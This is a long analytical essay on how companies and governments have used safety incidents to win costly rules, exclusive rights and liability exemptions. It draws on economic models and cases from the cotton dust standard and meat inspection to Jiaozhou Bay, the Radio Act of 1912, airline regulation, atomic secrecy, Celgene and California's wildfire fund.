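A company that wants a rule for its own profit can seldom win it by saying so. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle explained how such a company finds respectable allies. In 1976 Yandle had joined a US government council that reviewed proposed regulations. He was surprised to find that people from the regulated industries did not always oppose costly rules, and were occasionally afraid that he would get rid of those rules.

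His name for the theory comes from laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws because they object to drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to close for the day. The two groups don't need to cooperate or even like each other for the bootleggers to profit from a law that the Baptists justify in public.

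Regulators have their own reasons to adopt rules that companies profit from. Yandle thought that regulators try to minimise their own burdens, including the risk of making a mistake and the trouble of enforcement, and that simple rules applied to everyone are the easiest to administer. Such rules often impose a fixed cost, which falls hardest on small firms, so a regulator can help large companies without intending to.

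Yandle wrote that such efforts succeed most often where there is "an overarching public concern to be addressed". A safety incident creates that concern almost overnight. After the toy recalls, paediatricians played the role of the Baptists and large toy makers that of the bootleggers. The comparison is imperfect because bootleggers don't care about temperance, while toy executives may have cared a great deal about lead. The theory offers no way to measure how much of their support came from concern about safety and how much from the prospect of profit.

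### Why lobbying totals are a poor guide

It might seem that heavy spending on lobbying would reveal who is exploiting an incident. A simple model that economists call a Tullock contest suggests otherwise. Two sides compete for a prize worth *V*, such as a rule that one side wants and the other opposes. The favoured side spends *x*, its opponent spends *y*, and the favoured side wins with probability

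*ax* / (*ax* + *y*)

The number *a* measures how much the circumstances favour one side. When *a* is 1, equal spending gives both sides an equal chance. When *a* is 3, each dollar from the favoured side has as much effect as three from its opponent.

The favoured side chooses *x* to maximise its expected winnings minus its spending, *V* × *ax*/(*ax* + *y*) − *x*. Its opponent chooses *y* to maximise *V* × *y*/(*ax* + *y*) − *y*. Each side spends up to the point where one more dollar would add exactly one dollar to its expected winnings, which gives two conditions:

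*aVy* / (*ax* + *y*)² = 1

*aVx* / (*ax* + *y*)² = 1

Both can hold only if *x* equals *y*, so the two sides spend the same amount even though one of them has the advantage. Replacing *y* with *x* in either condition gives

*x* = *y* = *aV* / (1 + *a*)²

and the favoured side's chance of winning is *a*/(1 + *a*). The table gives the results for an illustrative prize of 100:

| Advantage (*a*) | Favoured side's chance of winning | Spending by each side | Favoured side's expected net gain | Opponent's expected net gain |
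|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 75% | 18.75 | 56.25 | 6.25 |
| 9 | 90% | 9 | 81 | 1 |

Suppose an incident raises *a* from 1 to 3 because the public now sympathises with the favoured side's argument. That side's chance of winning rises from 50 to 75 percent and its net gain more than doubles, yet each side spends a quarter less. The opponent spends less because its money now achieves less, and the favoured side can stay ahead while spending less. Anyone who looked only at lobbying reports would see spending fall just when the incident was helping one side most.

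The model holds the prize constant, but an incident may well increase it by putting a major new law on the agenda. When *a* is 3, spending rises above its old level if the prize grows by more than a third. Spending can therefore go up or down after an incident that helps a company, so a lobbying total, including Mattel's for 2008, isn't evidence either way of whether the company exploited the incident.

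### Did textile firms gain from the cotton dust standard?

These models show that companies can profit from a costly safety rule. It is harder to establish whether any have done so, and the best-known dispute concerns cotton dust, which causes a lung disease called byssinosis in textile workers. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US regulator of workplace safety, introduced dust limits that took effect in 1980. The textile makers' trade association challenged them up to the Supreme Court and lost in 1981. *Supreme Court Upholds OSHA's Cotton Dust Standard, Deals Setback to Cost-Benefit Analysis*, in Environmental Law Reporter, analysed the ruling at the time.

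In *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation*, Maloney and McCormick (1982) used share prices to find out which firms had gained from regulation. An event study like theirs estimates how a company's shares would have moved with the market and attributes the remaining change to the event. They examined the monthly returns of 14 textile firms over twelve months and found gains that market movements did not explain, for makers of both cotton and synthetic fabrics. They argued that a standard can cost some firms less than others, so prices could rise by more than the most efficient firms' costs.

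Hughes, Magat and Ricks (1986) disputed this result in *The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards*. They used daily stock returns around 17 events in the standard's history and found no advantage for larger cotton firms. Their best estimate was that cotton firms lost about 23 percent of their market value. But no single event had a significant effect, and the combined results were consistent with anything from an insignificant loss to OSHA's original cost estimate.

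The second study seems more convincing because daily price changes are less likely than monthly ones to reflect unrelated news, and 17 events are better evidence than a single year. The association's lawsuit also suggests that most of its members expected to lose money, though a few could have gained. The figure of 23 percent is still too uncertain to rely on.

A later study, *Economic Consequences of OSHA Cotton Dust Regulation* (Feroz, Haag and Raab, 1995), used company accounts instead of share prices to compare firms' revenue from 1974 to 1991 with the assets, equity and costs used to produce it. The surviving firms became more efficient after 1981, and large firms improved more than small ones. The number of small textile firms in their database fell by 43 percent, from 81 to 46, and the number of large ones by 24 percent, from 21 to 16. In clothing manufacture, however, the number of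 small firms fell by 46 percent and the number of large ones by 48 percent.

The textile figures fit the theory, but they don't show that the dust standard caused the difference. The study had no comparison group of firms that the standard did not affect, and firms could leave the database because they merged or changed their main business, as well as because they went bankrupt. Foreign competition was also growing, although Feroz and colleagues tried to account for imports. They also cite another explanation for the survivors' success, that the modern machinery mills bought to meet the standard made them more productive. In that case a mill could have gained without harming its competitors, though this leaves open why it had not bought the machinery earlier.

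### Large and small firms in other industries

Bartel and Thomas (1985), in *Predation through Regulation*, examined whether costly rules helped some companies at the expense of others across American manufacturing between 1974 and 1978. They separated a rule's direct effect, the cost of complying, from its indirect effect, the advantage a firm gains when the rule costs its competitors more. A firm can gain this advantage because it can comply more cheaply or because the government enforces the rule more strictly against its competitors.

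One study related profits and wages in each industry to its pollution-control costs and workplace-safety fines, and checked whether the relationship depended on firm size, the share of workers in unions, and location. It concluded that large, unionised firms in the North and Midwest gained wealth at the expense of small, non-union firms in the South and West. Unionised firms often had higher safety standards already, so the law made their competitors pay for safety measures that the unionised firms would have paid for anyway.

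This evidence is broader than that from the cotton dust studies, but less direct. Bartel and Thomas had averages for whole industries, so they inferred transfers between firms from differences between industries. They also used fines as a proxy for the cost of complying with safety rules. They acknowledged that their case for calling the regulations predatory was incomplete because they had not tested whether the public lost more than it gained.

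Small firms might also have an advantage. *How Large and Small Plants Fare under Environmental Regulation* (1983) raises the possibility that inspectors visit small plants less often and check them less carefully. In earlier work on OSHA, however, Bartel and Thomas found more enforcement per worker at small firms than at large ones. The pattern could differ between regulators.

### Small meat plants after Jack in the Box

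American meat inspection is the case closest to the toy recalls, because there too an incident led to a costly rule for a whole industry. In 1993, contaminated hamburgers from the restaurant chain Jack in the Box made hundreds of people ill and killed four children. In 1996, the US Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry plants to identify where contamination could occur and set up a plan to monitor and control it. The requirement took effect in stages by plant size (Choices, 2002). Part of the cost of writing and running such a plan is fixed, so the theory predicts that small plants would suffer most.

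Many small slaughterhouses did close. Muth, Karns and colleagues (2002), in *Exit of Meat Slaughter Plants During Implementation of the PR/HACCP Regulations*, found that smaller plants were much more likely to close while the rule was taking effect, even after accounting for other characteristics of the plant, its owner and its region. *Explaining Plant Exit in the U.S. Meat and Poultry Industries* also reports that size affected a slaughter plant's chance of closing. It covers 920 meat slaughter plants, 280 poultry slaughter plants and about 4,300 plants that only process meat. But small businesses close more often than large ones in most industries, so the useful comparison is with how often the same kinds of plant closed before the rule.

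Muth, Wohlgenant and Karns (2007), in *Did the Pathogen Reduction and Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points Regulation*, compared plant closures before, during and after the rule's introduction. Small and very small meat plants were more likely to close while the rule was taking effect than before it, and less likely to close afterwards. The rule may have brought forward some closures that would have happened within a few years anyway. If so, counting only closures while the rule was taking effect exaggerates its lasting effect. For small poultry plants, the study found little effect during the rule's introduction, but possibly some later.

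*Structural Change in the Meat and Poultry Industry*, however, found little sign that events between 1987 and 2002 had favoured either large or small plants. It used census data to estimate long-run costs in five parts of the industry, and found that costs rose in cattle slaughter, hog slaughter and prepared pork products. This is compatible with the earlier findings if small plants closed because they couldn't raise the money for the initial changes, and not because they were permanently more expensive to run. The rule therefore probably hastened the closure of some small slaughterhouses but did not clearly give large ones a lasting cost advantage.

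These studies don't show whether the rule was worth it, because they measure closures and costs, not infections. Requiring plants to identify and monitor the points where meat can become contaminated is a sensible response to an outbreak like the one in 1993. If the plants that closed had the worst hygiene, their closure was part of the benefit. If they were as clean as the survivors, customers lost local suppliers without the closures making meat any safer, and the remaining plants gained business they had done nothing to earn.

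## When have incidents led to exclusive rights?

Anyone who could meet the 1996 meat inspection rule could still open a new plant. An exclusive right goes further, because it keeps others out however careful they are. Governments and companies have obtained such rights after very different incidents, and in most of these cases someone had wanted the right, or something close to it, before the incident.

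### Jiaozhou Bay, 1897

On the night of 1 November 1897, armed men broke into a Catholic mission in Shandong, on China's east coast, and killed two German missionaries. Nobody has established who they were or why they attacked. Kaiser Wilhelm II heard the news on 6 November. The next day, after receiving assurance that the Russian tsar would not object, he ordered his East Asian squadron to seize Jiaozhou Bay, according to *Qingdao as a colony* (Steinmetz, 2009). About 500 troops landed on 14 November, and the Chinese commander yielded on instructions from Beijing.

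Germany presented its demands as atonement for the murders. In a treaty of January 1898, China agreed to help pay for new cathedrals in Shandong and never again to employ the province's former governor. The lease that China signed on 6 March, which gave Germany 553 square kilometres around the bay for 99 years, had much less to do with the killings. The text in German History in Documents and Images' *An "Unequal Treaty"* says that Germany wanted a place on the Chinese coast to repair ships and store supplies, as other powers had.

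Germany also gained commercial rights well beyond the port. German-Chinese companies could build two railways across Shandong, and Germans could mine coal within 15 kilometres of the tracks. *The Kiaochow Convention between Germany and China* required Chinese developers in the province who needed foreign capital or machinery to approach Germans first. They could turn to other countries only if the Germans declined.

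There is unusually good evidence that Germany wanted the site beforehand. Its envoys had asked China for a harbour after 1895, without success. In 1896 Rear Admiral Alfred Tirpitz, who then commanded the squadron, visited Jiaozhou and recommended occupying it, and that November the Kaiser told the navy to prepare a plan. The navy then sent a harbour engineer, Georg Franzius, to compare possible sites. His Berlin lecture, *Ein Ausflug nach Kiau-Tschou* (1898), described four months of inspecting ports from February 1897. He rejected Amoy, further south, because of its submerged rocks, unhealthy summers and lack of a hinterland to trade with. Jiaozhou had a sheltered anchorage and, by reputation, the healthiest climate in China. He submitted his official report about nine weeks before the missionaries died.

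Germany lacked an excuse and Russia's consent. The foreign ministry had held back for fear of alienating Russia, which had similar ambitions. German History in Documents and Images calls the Kaiser's rage at the murders "rather convenient". The squadron's new commander, Otto von Diederichs, cabled Berlin on 7 November to ask whether he might exploit the incidents in pursuit of further goals.

Historians widely regard the killings as a pretext, but it is unclear whether Germany would have taken the bay without them. Steinmetz thinks it eventually would have. Bönker (2013), in *Global Politics and Germany's Destiny "from an East Asian Perspective"*, gives some reason to doubt this. Tirpitz's view of Jiaozhou had changed by December 1896, and he opposed the seizure in the autumn of 1897, when he ran the navy ministry. The chancellor also advised caution. With its leaders divided, the government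 might have put off the seizure for years if the murders had not given the Kaiser a reason to overrule the doubters.

China lost control of land where at least 80,000 people lived, and Russia, Britain and France soon took leases of their own. Germany held the bay for 16 years of its 99-year lease, until Japanese forces captured it in 1914. The economic gain was smaller than the lease's promoters had hoped. Steinmetz writes that Krupp and Siemens would not invest, and that the colonial government ended up running most of the key industries.

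The lease did not make missionaries safer. Armed men raided the same mission again the following year, and the settlement contributed to the anger behind the Boxer Uprising of 1899–1900, whose targets included missionaries and Chinese Christians. Franzius told his audience that a new port, railways and mines would benefit China most of all. He may have believed this, but his argument concerned development rather than protecting people from murder.

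### The Radio Act of 1912

About 1,500 people died when the Titanic sank on 15 April 1912. Several ships heard its distress calls. The Californian was much closer than the ship that rescued the survivors, but it missed the calls because its only radio operator had gone to bed.

Congress dealt with that failure in July 1912 by requiring passenger ships to carry at least two radio operators, keep a constant radio watch and have a backup power supply. These rules served safety directly and gave nobody an exclusive right, but they did bring business to the companies that supplied radio equipment. Those companies had supported an earlier ship-radio bill in 1909. Howeth (1963) points out in *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* that the 1909 bill would have increased their sales without regulating them.

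The law that Congress passed in August 1912 addressed complaints about amateur radio transmitters. In the days after the Titanic sank, the public received confused and false reports about the ship, and the Marconi radio company's operators blamed amateurs for much of the confusion. The New York Herald's *President Moves to Stop Mob Rule of Wireless* (1912) appeared two days after the sinking. Until then, the Marconi company had been the loudest opponent of regulation.

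The U.S. Congress's *An Act to regulate radio communication* (1912) required a licence for nearly every non-government station. It closed the wavelengths between 600 and 1,600 metres to private and commercial stations, which left that range to the government. Without special permission, amateurs could use only wavelengths of 200 metres or less and at most one kilowatt of power. No new commercial station on shore could open within 15 nautical miles of certain naval stations, including those at Arlington and Key West. The Navy was to handle commercial messages at those naval stations, at rates it set subject to control by Congress.

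The same statute also contained real safety rules. Ships had to be able to send a distress call over 100 nautical miles, and every station had to give distress calls absolute priority. Ship and shore stations also had to exchange messages regardless of the make of equipment the other used. The Marconi company had previously refused to communicate with stations using other makes except in emergencies, so this rule took away its exclusive position.

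Amateurs lost the most under the Act. In the early 1920s they showed that short waves could cross the Atlantic with little power, but when the Act was passed, engineers believed that long waves carried furthest and that wavelengths below 200 metres were nearly useless. According to PBS, the government had also silenced amateurs during the First World War on grounds of national security. The Act remained in force until 1927, when Congress replaced it because it gave officials too little authority over the new business of broadcasting.

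Susan Douglas, a historian of early radio, told TVNewsCheck in *Titanic's Fate Sealed That of Broadcasting* (2012) that the Titanic disaster made it inevitable that people would see the spectrum as common property. But Howeth's chronology suggests that much of the change was coming anyway. The Navy had led a campaign for federal control since 1908, when the Senate failed to ratify the Berlin Convention, an international agreement on radio. In 1910 amateurs protested to a House subcommittee that regulation would almost end their activities, while a radio company asked only "to be let alone". The elections that autumn weakened the companies' allies in Congress.

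In February 1912, nearly two months before the Titanic sank, a Senate committee reopened the question of the Berlin Convention because other countries had withdrawn America's invitation to the next conference. The band closed to private stations, from 600 to 1,600 metres, came from that convention. Howeth was a retired naval captain who plainly sympathised with the Navy, but that doesn't affect the dates. The sinking probably made the law pass sooner and weakened the amateurs' bargaining position, but the Navy already had the idea of restricting private stations.

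Interference was a real danger, although it had not kept the Californian away. In 1909 the liner Republic collided with another ship in fog, and its radio call brought vessels that took about 1,650 people to safety. A careless amateur could have drowned out such a call. Radio equipment of the period also tuned poorly, so some separation between users made sense. But the need for separation doesn't determine who should have the best wavelengths. Amateurs complained, sometimes rightly, that the Navy suffered from interference because its receivers were out of date and its operators incompetent. Better naval equipment and the Act's requirements for cleaner signals and priority for distress calls might have achieved much of the safety gain with fewer wavelengths reserved.

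### The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938

In May 1935 an airliner crashed in Missouri and killed Bronson Cutting, a US senator. More fatal airline crashes followed in December 1936 and January 1937. Senators criticised the Bureau of Air Commerce, which both ran the navigation aids pilots relied on and investigated the crashes, so it could be judging its own work.

In response to airline crashes, the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 created an independent board to investigate accidents. It also required airlines to hold a certificate of "public convenience and necessity" for each route and gave the government control over fares, though no crash investigation had called for either measure. Under a grandfather clause, airlines that had flown a route regularly from 14 May 1938 until the Act took effect that August could obtain a permanent certificate almost automatically. A newcomer had to prove that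 the public needed another airline, and existing airlines could argue before the regulator that it did not.

The airlines badly wanted this protection. Carrying mail was their main source of income in the early 1930s, and in 1934 the government cancelled their contracts after a scandal over how officials had awarded them. It then put the routes out to competitive bidding, and some airlines bid extremely low to win a route and keep rivals off it. Eastern Air Lines offered to carry the mail between Houston and San Antonio for nothing. Edgar Gorrell, the head of the airlines' trade association, told Congress that the industry needed stability and protection from destructive competition.

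Supporters of the Act connected this with safety by arguing that an airline losing money will be tempted to save on maintenance, training and equipment. The argument has some merit, since inspectors in the 1930s could not be everywhere and a company close to bankruptcy has less to lose from a crash. But it justifies checking an applicant's finances, not refusing a well-funded newcomer because existing airlines already serve the route.

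The regulator, which from 1940 was the Civil Aeronautics Board, used its power to refuse newcomers for four decades. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications to enter the scheduled domestic industry, and approved none as trunk airlines, the carriers that flew the main routes. It did license smaller regional airlines from the 1940s, mostly for cities that the trunk airlines served badly or not at all. More than 150 other companies used a loophole to start flying without certificates and helped introduce cheap coach fares, but more than 90 percent of them eventually failed.

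Passengers also lost out by paying higher fares. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas were outside the Board's control, and by the 1970s they charged roughly half as much as regulated airlines on routes of similar length. Busy routes and good weather explained some of that difference, but not all of it. The protected companies have lasted well. In 2026 the three largest American airlines (American, Delta and United) had all received certificates under the grandfather clause.

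Accounts of the Act differ on whether the crashes or the industry's finances mattered more. The sequence of events suggests that the certificates originated in the industry's finances. A federal commission recommended economic regulation of airlines in January 1935, months before Cutting's death, and that summer Congress imposed a similar licensing system on interstate trucking companies. The crashes explain the independent accident board much better than they explain the certificates. They also made it hard for anyone in Congress to defend the existing arrangements, which helped the whole Act pass.

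The end of the system was a rough test of the argument that safety required a closed market. In 1978 Congress began to remove the controls on airline entry and fares but left safety regulation with the Federal Aviation Administration. New airlines entered, some old ones went bankrupt, and the rate of fatal accidents continued to fall. This shows that, at least by then, flying could become safer without a closed market, though improvements in aircraft and air traffic control over the same period could have hidden any harm from competition.

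### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected on 5 September 1945 with 109 documents about Soviet espionage. The Canadian, British and American governments kept his defection secret for five months. On 3 February 1946, the columnist Drew Pearson revealed on American radio that there was a spy ring in Canada, and arrests followed within two weeks. In March, British police arrested Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on the wartime atomic project in Canada and had passed information and uranium samples to the Soviet Union.

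Congress was then considering a bill by Senator Brien McMahon to put atomic energy under civilian control. The version McMahon introduced in December 1945 was fairly liberal about scientific information, and its section on the subject was titled "Dissemination of Information". After the spy scandal, a Senate committee rewrote the section and renamed it "Control of Information". Supporters of the stricter text argued that the bomb's secrets were leaking and that only tight control would keep them from the Soviet Union.

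The Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946, restricted all information about making atomic weapons, producing the material for them or using that material for power. This "restricted data" included information discovered outside the government, and it stayed restricted unless the government decided to release it. Anyone who passed it on with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty. The Act also banned exchanges with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Only the government could own the material in the United States, so private companies could not build their own reactors until Congress changed the law in 1954.

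The restrictions made no exception for Britain and Canada, which had contributed scientists and research to the wartime project. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in 1943 to work together on the bomb, and in 1944 to continue after the war. Those agreements were secret, and most members of Congress voted without knowing of them. McMahon reportedly told Churchill later that the Act would not have passed in that form if he had known about the agreements. Britain decided to build its own bomb and tested it in 1952. Full cooperation resumed only with a treaty in 1958, when the American nuclear weapons establishment had already grown enormously.

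Gouzenko's defection was one influence among several. The War Department had backed a rival bill with severe secrecy provisions in October 1945, before the public knew of the spy ring. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, had favoured strict secrecy throughout. Truman's administration was also growing reluctant to share, and in April 1946 it turned down a British request for help building an atomic plant. The scandal seems to have mattered most in the committee, where it strengthened the members who wanted tighter controls just as they were revising the text.

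Pearson's source is also disputed. Some historians suspect an official who wanted stricter controls, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, the official deliberately used a real incident by choosing when the public would learn of it, which is still far from staging one.

The Act came too late to preserve the American monopoly. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, had already given the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. Excluding Britain probably still kept some newer American work from Moscow, because Fuchs moved to Britain's own atomic laboratory in 1946 and continued to spy there. But Americans had also spied at Los Alamos, so nationality was a poor guide to who could keep a secret. Stricter vetting in all three countries might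 have been a better remedy, though in 1946 nobody knew how to make it reliable.

### Celgene and the generic makers

In the late 1950s and early 1960s, thalidomide, a sedative that many doctors gave to pregnant women for nausea, caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved the drug at the time, but in 1998 it approved it under the brand name Thalomid for a painful complication of leprosy. The FDA required the manufacturer, Celgene, to run a restricted distribution system. Doctors, pharmacies and patients had to register, women who could become pregnant had to take regular pregnancy tests, and pharmacies could dispense no more than four weeks' supply at a time. Celgene later ran a similar system for Revlimid, a related cancer drug that became its biggest product.

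These precautions had a clear safety purpose, and Celgene did not invent the danger to obtain them. But they also gave Celgene control over competitors' access to samples of its drugs. To win approval for a generic copy, a company must test it against the original to show that the body absorbs both in the same way. It normally buys the original from a wholesaler, but wholesalers could not freely sell Thalomid or Revlimid, so a generic maker had to ask Celgene. Celgene had also patented methods of distributing a drug under such a system, and could potentially use those patents against a competitor that tried to set up its own.

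Mylan, a maker of generic drugs, began seeking samples of Thalomid in 2004 and of Revlimid in 2009. Celgene asked for more information about Mylan's safety procedures and did not supply the drugs. The FDA reviewed Mylan's plan for Thalomid and indicated in 2007 that it would allow Celgene to provide samples for testing. The same year, Congress gave the agency broader powers to require restricted distribution and barred companies from using the safety measures to block or delay generic drugs. Congress gave generic makers no practical way to enforce that ban.

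Mylan sued Celgene for monopolisation in 2014. Celgene argued that a single birth defect caused by a mishandled sample would be a tragedy, could expose it to lawsuits and might lead to the drug being taken off the market, so it had the right to satisfy itself that anyone who received the drug would handle it safely. It also argued that American antitrust law usually doesn't require a company to help its competitors.

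The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, filed a brief in the case. It took no position on whether Celgene had broken the law, but argued that refusing to sell samples could be illegal and that a generic maker cannot compete without them. The judge refused to dismiss the main claims in December 2014, and in 2018 she narrowed the case but left part of it for trial. The companies settled in 2019, so no court finally decided whether Celgene's safety concern was a pretext.

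Celgene's safety defence was strongest before the FDA had reviewed Mylan's procedures. After that, Celgene was asking the court to trust its judgement over that of the agency responsible for the safety system, even though Celgene's sales depended on the outcome. Its concern about lawsuits was more reasonable, because the FDA's approval of a testing plan would not have stopped an injured family from suing Celgene.

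Congress addressed both points in the CREATES Act, which became law in December 2019. A generic maker that wants samples of a drug under restricted distribution must first get the FDA's authorisation, which depends on the generic maker's safety precautions. If the original manufacturer still does not sell on reasonable commercial terms, the generic maker can sue, and a court can order the sale and impose a financial penalty. The Act also shields the original manufacturer from liability for harm that results when a generic maker fails to follow proper safeguards during testing.

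Patients, insurers and generic makers bore the cost of the refusals, but the amount is hard to estimate. Celgene had revenue of $15.3 billion in 2018, most of it from Revlimid, but patents on the drug would have kept generics off the market for much of this period even if Celgene had sold samples to generic makers. The Congressional Budget Office expected the CREATES Act to save the federal government $3.8 billion over ten years across all drugs, which suggests that the problem extended well beyond Celgene.

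### Was exclusivity needed for safety?

The five rights differ most in whether an extra user would have been dangerous even if that user behaved well.

| Case | Who held the right | How long it lasted | Was exclusivity needed for the safety gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiaozhou Bay | Germany | 16 years | No, and missionaries were no safer |
| Radio wavelengths | US government | About 15 years | Partly, because users had to be kept apart |
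| Airline routes | Existing airlines | 40 years | No, safety rules could apply to newcomers |
| Atomic information | US government | 12 years against Britain | Possibly, for the most sensitive information |
| Drug samples | Celgene | About 15 years from Mylan's first request | No, once the FDA had checked the buyer's precautions |

Limiting the number of users is itself a safety measure when each additional user adds risk, however careful they are. A secret becomes harder to keep with each person who learns it, even if nearly all of them are loyal, and two radio stations on the same wavelength can block each other even if both operators are competent. But the danger from an additional airline depends mainly on how it trains its pilots and maintains its aircraft, and a regulator can inspect both. Similarly, the danger from a laboratory that handles thalidomide depends mainly on its procedures,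 which a regulator can also inspect.

Even where safety requires limiting how many can have access, it rarely determines who they should be. The US government could have given amateurs a better share of the wavelengths without assigning two stations to the same one. It could also have admitted a few vetted British scientists to particular projects. In both cases, the party that gained the exclusive right had a large say in its scope and made it broad.

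The Celgene case also differs from the others in its timing. Germany, the Navy, the airlines and the advocates of atomic secrecy each wanted something before an incident and used the incident to get it. Celgene received a safety duty decades after the birth defects, and the duty proved commercially valuable when competitors began asking for samples. A regulator that looked for opportunism only in the aftermath of a disaster would have missed this case.

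## When have crises led to exemptions and immunity?

In the CREATES Act, Congress gave drug makers a small liability shield that also helped their competitors. After larger disasters, governments have granted much broader relief from lawsuits, safety rules and competition law. Sometimes the company whose product or equipment had caused the damage benefited most.

### Lawsuits after the September 11 attacks

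President George W. Bush signed the Homeland Security Act on 25 November 2002, fourteen months after the attacks. The Act is best known for creating a new department, but it also limited lawsuits in several ways. The Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security Act of 2002* (2008), written for members of Congress, explains how each limit worked:

| Who received protection | Form of protection |
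|---|---|
| Sellers of approved anti-terrorism products | A cap on liability, equal to the insurance the government told them to buy |
| Airport security companies | A cap on liability for the September 11 crashes, equal to the insurance they held that day |
| Airlines | Government payment of losses above $100 million to people other than passengers, after a future attack |
| Makers and providers of smallpox vaccine | Injured people had to sue the government instead, and prove negligence |
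| Makers of vaccine ingredients | Injured people had to apply to a compensation programme before suing |

The SAFETY Act's liability protection for anti-terrorism products addresses a real problem. If a bomb detector misses one bomb, its maker could owe far more than it ever earned from the product, and may be unable to insure against that loss. *The Office of SAFETY Act Implementation*, from the Department of Homeland Security, says the law is meant to keep the threat of liability from deterring companies from selling products that could save lives.

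A seller asks the Department of Homeland Security to designate its product. The department's *Safety Act Legislation* lists criteria that include how useful the product is, whether it is ready to deploy, and whether the seller faces an extraordinarily large or unquantifiable risk of claims. Officials must also consider whether the seller would probably hold the product back without protection. If the department designates the product, the seller buys the required insurance, and its liability after a terrorist attack cannot exceed the amount of that coverage. Claimants have to sue in federal court and cannot win punitive damages.

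A seller can also apply for the "government contractor defence". Courts developed this defence for companies that build what the government has specified, such as a military helicopter, but the SAFETY Act extends it to products sold to private customers. A claimant can defeat it only by proving fraud or wilful misconduct in what the seller told the department. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Act's wording might protect a seller even from claims over manufacturing mistakes. The department reads it more narrowly, as covering claims over faulty designs and missing warnings.

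In *The SAFETY Act of 2002*, the law professor Anthony Sebok (2003) asked whether the law's protections were a special-interest giveaway. The criteria partly address that concern, because they require officials to consider whether the public would get the product without them. But if a protected product fails and the losses exceed the insurance, neither the seller nor the government has to pay the rest to the people who were hurt. The protections are still available, as *Terrorism Liability Protections Available Under the SAFETY Act* (Ramish, Bolinger and Dickinson, 2026) explains to potential applicants.

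The cap for airport security companies is harder to defend as an incentive, because it applied to attacks that had already happened. A company qualified only if it had started working directly for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) by February 2002, so Congress may have wanted to protect firms the government had needed during the changeover to federal screeners. But by the time the Act passed, federal employees had replaced the companies' screeners at almost every airport. The cap mainly moved the risk of an unpaid claim from the companies to the people suing them.

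### A clause nobody admitted writing

The protection for vaccine ingredients had almost nothing to do with terrorism. Since 1988, Americans injured by a childhood vaccine have had to apply to a federal compensation programme before suing the vaccine's maker for more than $1,000. The programme doesn't require proof of fault, but it pays at most $250,000 for pain and suffering. Some parents believed that thimerosal, a preservative containing mercury, had caused their children's autism. They tried to go straight to court by arguing that thimerosal was a contaminant, which the programme did not cover, rather than part of the vaccine. Later research found no link between thimerosal and autism.

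The Homeland Security Act declared that a vaccine's ingredients were not contaminants and applied this to lawsuits already under way. The drug company Eli Lilly, a leading target of the suits, appeared to benefit most. No member of Congress or the administration would acknowledge writing the clause, according to KFF Health News' *Author of Vaccine Liability Provision in Homeland Security Bill Uncertain*. The clause had earlier been part of a broader vaccine bill sponsored by Senator Bill Frist, according to the Pink Sheet's *Thimerosal provision has short shelf-life*.

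In the Pink Sheet's *Lilly Says Thimerosal Provision Is Clarification Of Existing Law, Not Change* (2002), Lilly said the clause only clarified existing law. Lilly had a good case. A judge who reviewed the question in September 2002 found that every federal court to rule on it had apparently already sent such claims to the programme. The clause would therefore mostly have removed the risk that a later court might disagree, which would have helped a company facing many lawsuits, but less than the headlines implied.

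Three Republican senators, Lincoln Chafee, Susan Collins and Olympia Snowe, objected to the clause, and Congress repealed it on 20 February 2003, less than three months after it became law. The repeal required officials to run the programme as if the clause had never existed.

There was an argument for the clause on its merits. LSU Law's *General Vaccine Provisions of the Homeland Security Act* warned that lawsuits designed to get around the programme could endanger the country's vaccine supply. But this was just as true before the attacks, which gave no new reason for the clause. The attacks did produce a bill that few legislators wanted to be seen opposing, and someone attached the clause to it. Using a bill this way falls strictly outside the definition of exploiting an incident, although the company benefits in the same way. It also fits Culpepper's account of quiet politics, since the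 clause survived only until people noticed it.

### California's wildfire fund

Unlike Eli Lilly, which had nothing to do with the attacks, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the electricity company for much of northern California, caused the disaster that led to its relief. In November 2018, PG&E's equipment started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people, and the company later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. It filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 and estimated the wildfire claims against it at $30 billion.

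California's courts hold an electricity company liable for property damage from its equipment even if the company was not careless. They reason that everyone who benefits from a public service should share the cost of the damage it does, so a company should be able to recover the money from its customers. But in 2017 the state regulator refused to let San Diego Gas & Electric charge customers $379 million for fires in 2007, because the company had not met the requirement to show that it had managed its system prudently. Investors saw that a company could owe billions without fault and be unable to recover the money. Credit-rating agencies downgraded the state's three large electricity companies and warned of further downgrades unless the state took meaningful action by 12 July 2019.

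Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1054 that day, and KQED's *Newsom Signs Wildfire Liability Bill* called it a big win for him. Under the terms described in the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *AB 1054* (2019), the companies' shareholders would put $7.5 billion into a new wildfire fund at once and $300 million a year for ten years, for a total of $10.5 billion. PG&E's share was 64.2 percent. Customers would contribute another $10.5 billion through a charge of about half a cent per kilowatt-hour. They were already paying that charge to cover an earlier energy crisis, and it was due to end after 2021. Their bills would therefore not rise, but they would lose the reduction they were due to get.

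The fund pays claims above $1 billion a year, or above the company's required insurance if that is higher. The regulator then examines the company's conduct. Previously the company had to prove that it had acted reasonably. Under AB 1054, the regulator presumes that a company with a valid safety certificate acted reasonably. If someone else, such as a customers' group, raises "serious doubt", the company has to prove that it did.

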